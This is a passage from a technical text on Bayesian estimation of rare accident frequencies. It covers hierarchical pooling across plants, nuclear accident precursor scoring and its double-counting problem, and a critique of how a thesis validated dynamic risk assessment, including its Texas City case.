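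These models need more inputs than the tank's event tree. In the valve example, the analyst needed the yearly chance of wear and the failure probabilities of a good valve and a worn one. Near-misses alone would rarely be enough to estimate all three, because a single failure could mean either that the valve was worn or that a good valve failed by chance. Inspections can show whether the valve was worn, so a dynamic network is most useful at a plant that regularly checks the condition of its barriers.

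### When a network is worth the extra effort

Bayesian networks take more work to build than event trees, and the work grows quickly with the number of connections. A node with two parents, each with two states, needs probabilities for four combinations. With ten such parents, it needs them for 1,024. For logic gates, these probabilities follow from the type of gate, but for human responses and partial failures, they usually have to come from experts.

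The extra work of using a Bayesian network is easiest to justify when the same fault can both cause the top event and disable a barrier, because updating the two sides of the bow-tie separately can then give badly wrong results. A network can also help when investigators want to trace an accident back to its likely causes, or when barriers have several observable conditions. If none of this applies, a network will give the same answer as a bow-tie, as it did for the original Universal Form Clamp estimate.

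The size of the correction matters too. Iddir (2015), in *Bow tie*, advises analysts to treat the calculated probabilities as orders of magnitude because the input data are so uncertain. By that standard, the drilling network's increase from 2.55 to 4.60 in a million is too small to mean much, while the fortyfold error in the depot example could change a decision. An event tree is usually enough for a tank with three barriers and its own record of demands. But if the same level sensor controls filling and triggers the alarm, a small network may be the clearest way to keep the estimate correct when somebody repairs or replaces the sensor.

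## Using data from other plants when a plant's own are few

The tank's relief system faced one demand in two years, and one demand provides little information, whatever statistical method is used. Other sites with the same kind of relief system may have recorded hundreds of demands. Without those records, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the prior. But if an analyst merges all the records into one count, a plant with a badly maintained valve gets the same estimate as the others.

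Plenty of data from other plants is available to merge with a plant's own. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2013) lists several industry-wide databases, including one in which participating companies pool records of their process safety incidents and another that the US Environmental Protection Agency developed.

### A model with two levels

A *hierarchical Bayesian model* lies between the two extremes. Each plant i has its own event rate λᵢ, and its count nᵢ in Tᵢ years follows a Poisson distribution, as before. The rates come from a shared distribution, Gamma(a, b), that describes how much plants vary. The analyst doesn't know a and b either, so gives them priors too, called *hyperpriors*.

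For given values of a and b, each plant's estimate is the familiar (a + nᵢ)/(b + Tᵢ). Rearranging it shows the compromise:

estimate = w × (plant's own rate) + (1 − w) × (average rate a/b), where w = Tᵢ/(Tᵢ + b)

The estimate for a plant with b years of data is halfway between the plant's own rate and the average. The analyst estimates the prior weight b from the differences between plants, rather than choosing it as in single-plant updating. If the plants differ no more than chance would explain, b is probably large and every estimate moves close to the average. If they differ a lot, b is probably small and each estimate stays close to the plant's own rate. Statisticians call this method *partial pooling*.

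### Three plants

Suppose three plants count cooling failures in the same type of reactor. Plant A is new and has had none in 2 years. Plant B has had 4 in 10 years and plant C has had 18 in 10 years. Together they have had 22 failures in 22 plant-years, so the pooled rate is 1 failure per plant per year.

To keep the arithmetic short, fix the average at 1 a year, which makes a equal to b, and allow only three values of b, all equally likely at the start. The probability of n events in T years is then

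P(n) = [Γ(a + n) / (Γ(a) n!)] × [b/(b + T)]^a × [T/(b + T)]^n

This is the negative binomial formula used earlier to predict next year's excursions, extended to T years. Multiplying the results for the three plants gives the likelihood of each value of b. We then use Bayes' theorem to combine these likelihoods with the prior for b, which gives the posterior probability of each value.

| Prior weight b | Probability of the three counts | Posterior probability of b | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C |
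|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4 in 10,000 | 69% | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1.73 |
| 10 years | 1.2 in 10,000 | 25% | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 100 years | 0.26 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.61 |

The estimates for plants B and C stay fairly close to the plants' own rates of 0.4 and 1.8. The estimate for plant A moves about halfway from zero to the average.

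If B had recorded 10 failures and C 12, the total would be the same but the plants would look alike, and the posterior probability that b is 100 years would rise from 5% to 53%. Plant A's estimate would rise to 0.85 a year, even though its own record is unchanged.

Three plants provide little information about how much plants vary, so the hyperprior still matters. With the original counts, an analyst who began 80% sure that b was 100 years, and split the rest evenly, would get 0.63 for plant A instead of 0.49. A full analysis would also treat the average rate as unknown and would normally use simulation. Empirical Bayes, a common shortcut that Quigley and colleagues used for train derailments, fixes the shared distribution at its best estimate. It can understate the uncertainty when there are few plants.

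The shared distribution also provides a prior for a fourth plant with no record. If b is 1 year, that plant's rate has a 90% chance of being between 0.05 and 3.0 a year. If b is 100 years, the range is 0.84 to 1.17.

### How strong the pull should be

The same model works for barriers, with a beta distribution in place of the gamma. *Modeling Rare Events Under Uncertainties* (El-Gheriani, 2017) applies it to a device with records from ten sources, each with 0 to 10 failures in 100 to 185 trials. The plain average of the ten failure probabilities is 1.85%, and the hierarchical mean is 2.09%. The 95% interval around the hierarchical mean runs from 0.009% to 8.4%, although El-Gheriani calls that mean the "precise value". The interval is more useful than the mean because it shows how little we can infer about an eleventh source from these ten.

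El-Gheriani then adds a new record of seven failures in 125 trials, or 5.6%. A single beta prior with the published mean and upper limit would have a weight of about 40 trials, giving an updated estimate of (0.8 + 7)/(40 + 125), or 4.7%. El-Gheriani gets 2.6%, which would require a prior weight of several hundred trials. This is probably because El-Gheriani takes a shortcut and updates with the mean simulated values of the two beta parameters, and a few very large draws can inflate those means. The resulting estimate makes a site with an unusually bad record look nearly average.

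Major accidents are too rare to show whether partial pooling predicts well, but hard drives fail often enough. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) covers 504,624 drives of 99 models, with 31,881 failures. Amer and Long fitted statistical models to earlier records and tested them on nine successive later years. A fixed lifetime curve common in storage simulations, roughly equivalent to a generic failure table, predicted 2.4 times as many failures as occurred. Allowing for differences between drive models improved the predictions much more than refining the shape of the curve.

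However, letting the drive models differ more sometimes made the forecasts worse. When each drive model had its own wear-out pattern, the forecasts exceeded the observed total by 50% to 73%. With a common pattern and shared annual variation, the forecasts were within 4% of that total.

Their result on uncertainty is a warning about the three-plant model above, which assumes that each plant's rate stays constant. In well-observed groups, forecast ranges meant to contain 95% of annual failure counts contained only 44% when the model left out good and bad years, and 92% when it included them. Plants have good and bad years too, so a hierarchical model that ignores them will probably give ranges that are too narrow.

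### Offshore blowouts

Offshore drilling has become a standard test case for these models, since blowouts are rare and their precursors are not. Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis of major accidents*, combined a hierarchical model with a *multinomial likelihood*, which gives the probability of all the end-state counts at once. If an initiating event finishes in end state k with probability pₖ, the likelihood is proportional to

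p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × … × p_K^n_K

The probabilities must add up to one, so data on near-accidents also carry information about accidents.

The tank shows what this does and doesn't add. Its ten excursions had end-state counts of 7, 2, 1 and 0. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the failure probabilities of its three barriers, the multinomial likelihood is

(1 − x₁)⁷ × [x₁(1 − x₂)]² × [x₁x₂(1 − x₃)] = x₁³(1 − x₁)⁷ × x₂(1 − x₂)² × (1 − x₃)

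The right-hand side is the product of the three binomial likelihoods from the earlier update, for three failures in ten demands, one in three, and none in one. For an event tree, the multinomial likelihood therefore contains the same evidence as the barrier counts, and any difference in the answer must come from the prior.

That difference can be large. Suppose an analyst puts a prior directly on the end states, using a Dirichlet distribution (the extension of the beta to more than two outcomes) with a weight of ten excursions. The tank's ten near-misses would then halve the estimated chance that an excursion becomes a major release, from 5 to 2.5 in 100,000, whether the operators or the relief system had stopped them. With priors on the barriers, the same ten events raise the estimate to 17 in 100,000. A multinomial model should therefore keep the order of the barriers in its prior, because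 otherwise even the closest calls will lower the estimate.

For blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico, the useful precursors are kicks, leaks and failures of the blowout preventer, a stack of valves that can seal the well in an emergency. Data from many rigs give a distribution for each step in the event tree, and a rig's own near-misses then update those distributions for that rig.

Khakzad and colleagues claim "outperformance compared to conventional approaches" in their abstract but don't quantify it there. Related studies make similar claims on weak grounds. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, which uses the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout as its case study, favours the hierarchical method partly because its results are "more consistent" than those of conventional Bayes. El-Gheriani points to the difference between the hierarchical mean and the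 plain average. Neither consistency nor a difference between estimates shows which estimate is more accurate. The stronger argument for hierarchical models is that they allow for differences between sources, which a single pooled rate cannot.

El-Gheriani objects that earlier precursor studies counted Gulf of Mexico blowouts caused by ship collisions, storms and hurricanes. A blowout that starts when a ship hits a platform doesn't follow the usual sequence of a kick and then a failed preventer. Counting it as if it did makes the barriers against kicks look worse than they are.

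Later work focused more on the model's structure than on the data. *A Flexible Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling Technique for Risk Analysis of Major Accidents* (Yu, Khan and Veitch, 2017) presents a model whose parameters can depend on one another. Like the Bayesian networks described earlier, it can be used to work backwards from an accident to its causes. El-Gheriani gets a similar result by feeding hierarchical estimates into a Bayesian network.

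### Incident rates by company

Seider's group had already tried using pooled data on the chemical industry. In *Operational risk assessment of chemical industries by exploiting accident databases* (2007), Meel, O'Neill and colleagues used reports of spills, releases and other incidents from the US National Response Center's database. They estimated the rate of incidents at various chemical and petrochemical companies, and the probabilities of different causes and of failures in different types of equipment. They checked the predictions by cross-validation, fitting a model to part of the data and using it to predict the rest.

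Meel and colleagues found that predictions for specific plants and chemicals differed from the overall ones. These differences affect prevention as well as the accident estimate. If operator errors cause most incidents at one plant and equipment failures cause most at another, both plants would misdirect their maintenance budgets by relying on the industry's average mix of causes.

This kind of cross-validation can test only predictions of incidents, which are common. The study handled disasters separately, by fitting distributions to losses above a threshold. A company's yearly count of incidents may predict its next year well, but comparing the safety of two companies also requires knowing how much equipment each has in service. A company with twenty plants will usually report more spills than a company with two, even if its plants are safer.

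### When plants are not similar enough

Partial pooling requires the plants to be *exchangeable*, though not identical. This means that before seeing the counts, the analyst has no reason to expect one plant's rate to be higher than another's. If plant C is known to have an older cooling system, the three plants are not exchangeable, and the analyst should use C's data to estimate A's rate only if A has the old system too. The analyst can sort plants into groups, each with its own shared distribution, or include the age of the system in the model. A group can also consist of similar equipment from different sites. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) considers pooling compartments of the same type across different ships.

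Equipment of the same type can differ enormously in design and use, and so in how often it fails. *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities* (Ortiz, Ruiz-Castro and colleagues, 2026) lists four published failure rates for radio-frequency amplifiers, ranging from about one failure in 25 years to one in 20 hours. Giving the four equal weight produces an average of one failure every 77 hours, which is not close to any of the four rates and is over 2,000 times either of the two lowest.

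Reporting practice can mislead just as badly and is harder to see. In *Comparative Assessment of Severe Accidents Risk in the Energy Sector*, Spada, Burgherr and Hirschberg analysed Chinese coal accidents separately because those before 1994 were heavily under-reported. In the three-plant example, suppose that plant B had recorded only a quarter of its cooling failures. Its 10 years then count as 2.5 years of complete records, and its rate becomes 1.6 a year, close to plant C's. The pooled rate rises to about 1.5. Using that average raises plant A's estimate from 0.49 to 1.1 a year, so plant B's poor records had made plant A look safer than it should have.

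Rates can also change over time. Halim (2019) analysed 137 fires on the US Outer Continental Shelf and found that the factors behind them did not occur at constant rates, so a long pooled record may not describe current conditions at any site.

Pooling different kinds of event carries a similar risk. Tewari and Paiva (2022), in *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments*, use one model for near-misses and injuries, on a severity scale from no injury to multiple deaths. Each report includes both the harm that occurred and the worst that could have occurred, so near-misses help to estimate how severe the next incident may be. But they restrict the model to occupational hazards and leave out risks from the process and its equipment. Elliott (2007) supports that restriction, having found only weak evidence that US chemical facilities with fewer occupational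 injuries and illnesses also had fewer major accidents. A plant's injury record is therefore a poor substitute for data on process equipment such as relief valves.

Ortiz and colleagues recommend that a panel of experts decide which records are similar enough to use, led by a facilitator who gives no technical opinions. The experts score each record from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the target equipment in design, operating conditions and pattern of use. The panel averages the scores, giving more weight to the features that matter most, and keeps the records above a threshold. A lower threshold lets in more records, but less relevant ones. In their simulations, adding three dissimilar sources to five good ones raised the average failure rate by about 20%, while adding them to fifty good ones raised it by only 3%. The threshold therefore matters most when there are few sources, and analysts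 are also most tempted to lower it then.

As a second check, the analyst can leave out one plant, predict its count from the others, and see how surprising the real count is. Plants A and B had four cooling failures in 12 years between them. If plant C had the same underlying rate, the chance of 18 or more failures in its 10 years would be about one in 6,000, so a single pooled rate is untenable. The analyst can't tell from this calculation whether C has worse pumps or staff who record failures more diligently. Somebody has to visit the plant to find out, and the answer determines whether C's record should influence the estimate for plant A.

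## Scoring each near-miss by how close it came to an accident

Pooling records works only for plants that are similar enough. American nuclear plants differ in their pumps, power supplies and layouts, so analysts in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Accident Sequence Precursor programme put each event into a risk model of the plant where it happened. They then calculate a *conditional accident probability*, the probability that the event would have become an accident, given what had already failed. For a reactor, the accident is core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to break down or melt.

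The same calculation works for the tank. The analyst sets whatever failed during the event to "failed" and leaves every other barrier at its normal failure probability, even if it worked on the day. With the design-stage probabilities of 10%, 5% and 1%, the scores are:

| What stopped the excursion | What had already failed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Nothing | 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005 |
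| Automatic shut-off | Operators | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 |
| Relief system | Operators and shut-off | 0.01 |

The excursion that reached the relief system therefore came 200 times closer to a major release than one that the operators stopped.

### From an event report to a score

American law requires nuclear plants to report failures of safety functions. Inspectors work permanently at each plant and penalties are severe, so compliance is "virtually absolute", according to Sattison. Under-reporting is therefore a smaller problem than at a chemical plant. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out what happens to the reports:

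1. Idaho National Laboratory screens them for events such as a complicated shutdown, a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. About 85% drop out.
2. An analyst reviews the rest and removes those that a simple calculation shows to be minor.
3. For each remaining event, the analyst compares what happened with the plant's risk model and changes the model if it lacks something relevant.
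4. The analyst enters the failures, allows for repairs the crew could have made, and calculates the probability of core damage.
5. A second analyst checks the work. If the event counts as a precursor, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment.

*An interpretation of accident precursor data* (1993) explains that the analysts allow for repairs by giving an observed failure the probability that the crew would not have recovered from it. If the crew had an even chance of restarting a broken pump in time, the failure would enter the model with a probability of 0.5 rather than 1.

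This procedure applies when an initiating event has occurred. Often, though, a test finds broken equipment that nobody has needed yet. The score is then the extra probability of core damage that built up while the equipment was out of action:

score = (core damage frequency with the fault − normal core damage frequency) × duration of the fault

Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is normally 1 in 100,000 a year and rises to 3 in 100,000 when an emergency diesel generator is broken. If the generator was broken for 90 days, the score is the increase in frequency times the fraction of a year it lasted, 0.00002 × 90/365, or about 5 in a million. When two faults overlap, the analyst calculates the risk for the overlapping period separately, because losing two pumps at once can be much worse than losing each in turn.

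An event is normally a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million. It is an "important" precursor if the score is at least 1 in 10,000, and a "significant" one, which the NRC reports to Congress, if it is at least 1 in 1,000. For initiating events, the minimum score for a precursor is either 1 in a million or the score for a standard loss of cooling in the plant's model, whichever is higher. This rule is meant to exclude routine shutdowns.

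Under this rule, an event can be left out while one with a lower score counts. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, the reactor shut down, and part of the plant lost outside power. The event scored 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor. A loss of outside power at South Texas that July scored 4 in a million and did count, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Because thresholds differ between plants, the number of precursors is not a count of all events above a fixed level of danger.

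### Scoring the Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the seal around some electrical cables. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems. The operators shut the reactor down, but the fuel kept producing heat and needed water. They could either pump water in at high pressure or open relief valves to lower the pressure and use weaker pumps, and they chose to lower the pressure. That evening the relief valves failed closed, and the operators took more than three hours to regain control of them. The water never fell to the level of the fuel.

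In the programme's first report, Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, gave the fire a score of 0.39. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, recalculated it and got less than 0.004. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) compared the two in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*:

| Failure | Original probability | INPO's probability |
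|---|---|---|
| High-pressure water supply | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure water supply | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Core damage | 0.39 | Less than 0.004 |

In the original tree, the high-pressure supply has already failed. Core damage occurs if the operators cannot lower the pressure (0.25), or if they can but the low-pressure supply fails (0.75 × 0.1), for a total probability of 0.325. The tree's last branch is long-term cooling. If its failure probability is 0.1, it adds 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0675, which brings the total to the published 0.39.

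Most of the disagreement is about the high-pressure supply, where the two probabilities differ by a factor of 20. One high-pressure pump worked throughout the fire and delivered about 100 gallons a minute. The core needed about 218 gallons a minute 40 minutes after the shutdown. The operators could have raised the flow to about 225 by opening a single valve, but they did not. The original score did not count this option, while INPO assumed that a crew in the middle of a fire would almost certainly use it or find another. The records of the fire cannot settle which is closer to the truth, because that depends on what the crew would have done if everything else had failed.

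### An industry estimate from summed scores

A score of 0.39 can be read as 39% of an accident. If the scores are correct and do not overlap, their sum is the number of accidents that the fleet should have expected from those events. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) set out the reasoning in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, and it leads to a simple formula:

core damage frequency ≈ sum of the scores / reactor-years of operation

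Minarick and Kukielka applied this to American reactors from 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, of which 52 scored at least 1 in 1,000. Dividing by 432 reactor-years and roughly allowing for multiple counting, they estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years.

The upper figure corresponds to 1.94 expected accidents, and three events account for about 1.65 of them. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island scored 1 because it damaged the core. Browns Ferry added about 0.4, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, during which a steam generator boiled dry, added about 0.25. The other precursors together added only about 0.3, although analysing them took most of the work.

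The estimate was controversial because it was far higher than those from plant risk models. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had put the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times lower. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a core can be severely damaged without melting. But if the 1975 figure had been right for severe damage, the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island in 432 reactor-years would have been only about 2%.

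William Cottrell, who directed the centre that produced the 1982 report, warned in its preface that the estimate could be two or three times too low or 10 to 100 times too high. The estimate was meant to describe the years before 1980, since plants made many changes after Three Mile Island.

### The 1983 critique

Basin and colleagues worked for Science Applications, the company that had employed Minarick and Kukielka to do the study. They nevertheless concluded that the study's scores were good enough to rank events but not to measure the frequency of core damage.

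One reason was that the records were incomplete. Plants did not have to report every failure outside the safety systems, and the reporting rules changed during the period. The study also covered only American reactors, which had less than a third of the commercial operating experience outside the communist countries. Missing precursors would make the sum too low, but the study also counted some partial failures as complete ones, which would make it too high.

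The event trees were another weakness. The study used one standard set for each of the two main reactor types, with industry-average failure probabilities. But estimates of the reliability of the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies cooling water when the main supply fails, differed by up to a factor of 100 between plants. A failure could therefore get the same score at a plant with several good alternatives as at one with none.

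The allowance for repairs was also crude. The study usually assumed a 90% chance of success if the crew could easily fix a fault from the control room, 50% if they had to go to the equipment, and no chance if a quick repair was impossible. The choice of category was a matter of judgement, and moving a fault from the first to the second multiplied the estimated probability that it would persist by five. INPO judged events more favourably, and its scores were lower for all but one of those it recalculated. Basin and colleagues attributed much of the difference to systematic bias between the two groups.

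They also questioned the score of 1 for Three Mile Island. The stuck relief valve might have closed, or the operators might have noticed it sooner, so the same initial failures would not always have damaged the core. One could instead treat only the early part of the accident as the precursor and give the later failures their normal probabilities. If that had led to a score of 0.1, for example, the upper estimate would have fallen from 4.5 to 2.4 per 1,000 reactor-years.

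The choice of where the precursor ends can also lower a score. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The programme later scored that event at 1 in 1,000, although a similar failure led to core damage at Three Mile Island 18 months after the Davis-Besse event. The accident is a reason to check what the model assumed about the operators, though one accident does not prove that the score was too low.

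### Why adding scores counts the same risk more than once

Even if every score is correct, their sum can be too high. Suppose the tank's design figures are exactly right, so it has two excursions a year and one major release in 10,000 years. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the failure probabilities of the three barriers, the sum of the scores, including a score of 1 for each release, will average

true rate × [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃) + 1]

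The four terms in the brackets come from the four end states. With probabilities of 10%, 5% and 1%, the terms add up to 3.84, so the summed scores would predict nearly four releases in 10,000 years instead of one.

This happens because each level of the tree gives a complete estimate on its own. Scoring every excursion at 0.00005 gives the right answer on average. Scoring only the excursions that the operators didn't stop, at 0.0005 each, also gives the right answer on average, because they are ten times rarer but score ten times higher. Adding the levels together counts the same possible release again at each level.

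The tank's ten recorded excursions have a total score of 0.011 over two years, or 57 releases in 10,000 years. The Bayesian update gives 6.9. Using one level at a time gives 2.5 releases in 10,000 years from all ten excursions, 7.5 from the three that got past the operators, and 50 from the one that reached the relief system. The last figure is so high because it depends on a single event that was unlikely to happen in two years.

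Scores for broken equipment can cause a similar problem. Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.04 times a year and its backup generators are broken 1% of the time. It should lose all power 4 times in 10,000 years. Scoring either the power cuts or the periods when the generators were broken gives that figure, so adding the two gives 8. The 1982 estimate avoided this particular error by adding up only the scores of actual initiating events.

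A corrected estimator has to count each path to an accident only once. Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson each proposed an alternative to the simple sum. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* (1998) compared all three with the sum on precursors from 1990 to 1993, to find out how much the sum's upward bias matters in practice. Such a comparison can show how much the estimators disagree, but not which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true frequency.

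Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) developed a Bayesian alternative in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, and other researchers later used their data to test a method for process plants. A Bayesian approach is useful here because a total dominated by two or three events is very uncertain, and the simple sum doesn't show this. In a basic version, the analyst assigns one distribution to the rate of precursors and another to the average score, then samples from both, as for the tank, to get a range for the core damage frequency. The range will still be too high if the scores overlap, so the estimate also needs a rule for counting each path once.

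All of these methods still depend on the plant models. If a model omits a way for the core to be damaged, the scores will omit it too, so a sum of those scores cannot be an independent check on the model's own estimate. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its models did not cover 30% of the precursors between 2000 and 2010. According to Sattison, the programme's report for 1990 scored 28 precursors but listed another 53 potentially significant events that the analysts could not practically score or knew too little about. Those events added nothing to the total, and they may be more useful for improving the models than for estimating a frequency.

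### Later experience

The estimate fell quickly after Three Mile Island. Sattison gives 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979 and 0.16 for 1980 and 1981. One accident in 432 reactor-years would by itself give the first figure. The number of precursors per year was about the same in both periods, but the later ones were less serious. Wheatley and colleagues later estimated 0.06 per 1,000 for American reactors from 1980 onwards, with an 80% range of 0.04 to 0.08. This is close to the estimates from modern plant models, most of which are below 0.1 per 1,000.

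American reactors ran for about 3,440 reactor-years in that later period without core damage. Even the lower of the 1982 figures, 1.7 per 1,000 reactor-years, would have implied about six accidents, with a 0.3% chance of none. Either the reactors became much safer or the original estimate was too high, and the record doesn't show which. The record is also a weak test of the newer estimate. At 0.06 per 1,000, only 0.2 accidents would be expected, and by the rule of three the record rules out only rates above about 0.9 per 1,000.

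The worldwide record is less reassuring. Five commercial reactors suffered core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years, counting the three at Fukushima separately, or 0.33 per 1,000. After Fukushima, critics complained that plant models gave much lower figures than simple counts like this one, as Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) recount in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*. The worldwide figure mixes very different reactors, so it is a poor estimate for any one plant. But Fukushima exposed a limit of precursor scores, because a record of ordinary equipment failures gave little warning of a flood that disabled several barriers at once. For Japan, South Korea and India together, Wheatley and colleagues estimated 0.14 per 1,000 reactor-years without the events of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and 1.35 with them.

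### The programme today

The NRC now says the programme is meant to find precursors, improve the agency's plant models, check whether its other safety programmes work, and pass lessons to plant operators. It does not list estimating the industry's core damage frequency as an aim. The annual reports for 1984 to 1986 had already replaced the average frequency with tables counting the precursors in each score range. Sattison warns against inferring a risk trend from the older reports, because the selection rules and models changed so often.

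The models are now specific to each plant and cover more hazards. Analysts have included earthquakes when scoring equipment faults since 2018 and high winds since 2020, but most of the models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant. When a model leaves these out, the analyst has to judge from other studies whether the extra risk would push an event over the threshold. The omission could matter a lot, since the near-miss at Browns Ferry was a fire inside the plant.

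NRC still reports on the programme every year, and released the *2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. In 2024, analysts screened 165 reports and selected 24 for further study. Nine of those described precursors, and an inspection identified a tenth. NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, which it says is the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. The overall rate of precursors showed no significant trend over that period, although it fell at boiling-water reactors. Failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, matching the record set from 1990 to 1992.

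The most recent significant precursor on NRC's list is from 2002, when severe corrosion was found in the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, along with other faults. Together, these problems scored 6 in 1,000. In its fiscal year 2025 report to Congress, NRC found that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met its criteria for an abnormal occurrence, which include significant precursors.

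NRC still publishes a figure based on total risk, the "ASP index", which tracks the average risk per plant from all precursors each year, including long-lasting faults. The index resembles the old industry estimate, but NRC uses it to look for trends and does not present it as a core damage frequency. It showed no significant trend from 2015 to 2024, and NRC takes the lack of increase in precursor rates as evidence that plants are managing their risks effectively.

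The data do not fully support that conclusion. Two losses of outside power account for about 65% of the total risk from the 74 precursors. If such events happen at random, two in a decade is consistent with a long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2 per decade, so the risk from the most serious events could double without a detectable trend.

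## Testing the updated estimate against what happened

The tank's updated estimate was one major release in 1,450 years, so nobody can check it by watching the tank. Kalantarnia's thesis uses three other kinds of evidence: a count of more frequent events at nuclear reactors, a five-year record from an offshore platform, and the history of a refinery that later exploded. It presents all three as support for dynamic risk assessment, but none of them really tests the method's forecasts.

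### A forecast of events already counted

American pressurised-water reactors lost their outside power supply twice in 1993. Kalantarnia put those two events into the gamma–Poisson formula, with prior parameters of 0.5 and 0.2 and an exposure of one year:

(0.5 + 2) / (0.2 + 1) = 2.08

The thesis compares this "prediction" with the same two reported events that are in the formula's numerator, and concludes that the match "confirms the applicability and predictability of this approach". The formula actually forecasts the following year, for which the thesis has no count. The prior has so little weight that the result is bound to be close to whatever count goes in, and any number of events from zero to five would have matched after rounding.

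The inputs are also wrong. Another table in the thesis gives the prior mean as 0.1 events per reactor-year, so the 0.2 must be 1/b, and b is 5. The exposure was 37.9 reactor-years, not one year. The corrected posterior mean is (0.5 + 2)/(5 + 37.9), or 0.058 per reactor-year. That implies 2.2 events over another 37.9 reactor-years, which is close to 2.08 only by coincidence.

A fairer test would have used the prior alone. Before the 1993 data, it implied 3.8 events, with a 59% chance of two or fewer, so the actual count was unsurprising. But the prior was so vague that few outcomes could have been evidence against it. It also gave a 10% chance of more than ten events.

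Kalantarnia also compares the updated core damage probabilities with those that Johnson and Rasmuson had calculated from the same data, and calls the two sets consistent. This comparison tests the arithmetic but not whether the forecasts were accurate. However, the probability of one of the 19 paths to core damage is 100 times higher in the thesis than in Johnson and Rasmuson's calculation, and the estimates for the most likely path differ by a factor of three.

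### Five years on an offshore platform

The next study concerns a separator, a vessel that splits crude oil into oil and gas. Its event tree begins with excess flow through the inlet and has 43 end states. The five-year record contains 280 precursors and no release. The estimated probability that an excess flow ends in a release nevertheless rises about 7,200-fold, from 1.6 in a billion to about 1 in 87,000. The study multiplies this probability by $3 million to estimate the loss from releases, which rises from half a cent to $34.50.

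The absence of a release does not help decide between the two estimates, because even the higher one implies only 0.003 expected releases from 280 excess flows.

It is also unclear where the 280 precursors came from. Kalantarnia describes them as data recorded while the unit was running, but gives the source of the table as "safety expert feedback". Every path through the tree starts with an excess flow, so for 280 precursors there must have been 280 excess flows. The thesis's forecast of initiating events assumes only two in five years. The expected loss from releases is about $14 a year with two excess flows and $1,900 with 280.

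The barrier counts are hard to believe too. The safety relief valve failed on 84 of 119 demands, although its design failure probability was 0.15%. No sensible operator would keep a separator running with such a valve, so the counts were probably made up to illustrate the arithmetic. The prior for this valve carries as much weight as 53,333 observed demands, so even 84 failures raise the estimate only to 0.31%.

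Records for two other units on the platform do include releases, and they allow a simple check of whether the final estimates fit the data behind them:

| Unit | Sequences in five years | Releases in the record | Releases implied by the final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 280 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Compressor | 77 | 5 | 0.03 |
| Flash drum | 170 | 8 | 0.2 |

The estimates for the compressor and flash drum fail this check badly. They are far too low if the records are real, and if the records are invented, the study provides no evidence about real equipment.

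The separator's estimate rose because each year's data pulled it further from priors that were much too optimistic. Kalantarnia interprets the rising curves as a sign that the equipment was deteriorating, but the separator's record does not support this. Its relief valve failed on 73% of demands in both the first and fifth years, its flow controller failed on 45% and 47%, and the number of precursors fell from 66 to 43. An analyst can check whether a barrier is wearing out by comparing its failure rate in separate periods. A cumulative estimate is less reliable for this because it can rise for years after an overly optimistic prior, even if nothing changes.

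### Texas City with hindsight

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a 170-foot distillation tower called the raffinate splitter. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes how they pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out. The tower overfilled, its relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a blowdown drum's open stack and formed a vapour cloud. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

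Kalantarnia asked whether dynamic risk assessment could have predicted the accident. The event tree begins with excess feed to the splitter and has 190 end states. The data include eight releases and fires at the same process unit from 1994 to 2004. The estimated loss from releases rises every year, from $2,590 to $96,600, as the probability of a release increases from 0.026% to 0.97%. Kalantarnia concludes that the accident was predictable and that using the method might have prevented it.

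The refinery probably could not have produced this curve before the explosion. Kalantarnia chose the scenario by reading the accident reports, whereas, according to the CSB, BP's staff had marked overfilling the splitter as not credible. Investigators also compiled the list of eight events after the explosion, and three of those events were not in any BP database.

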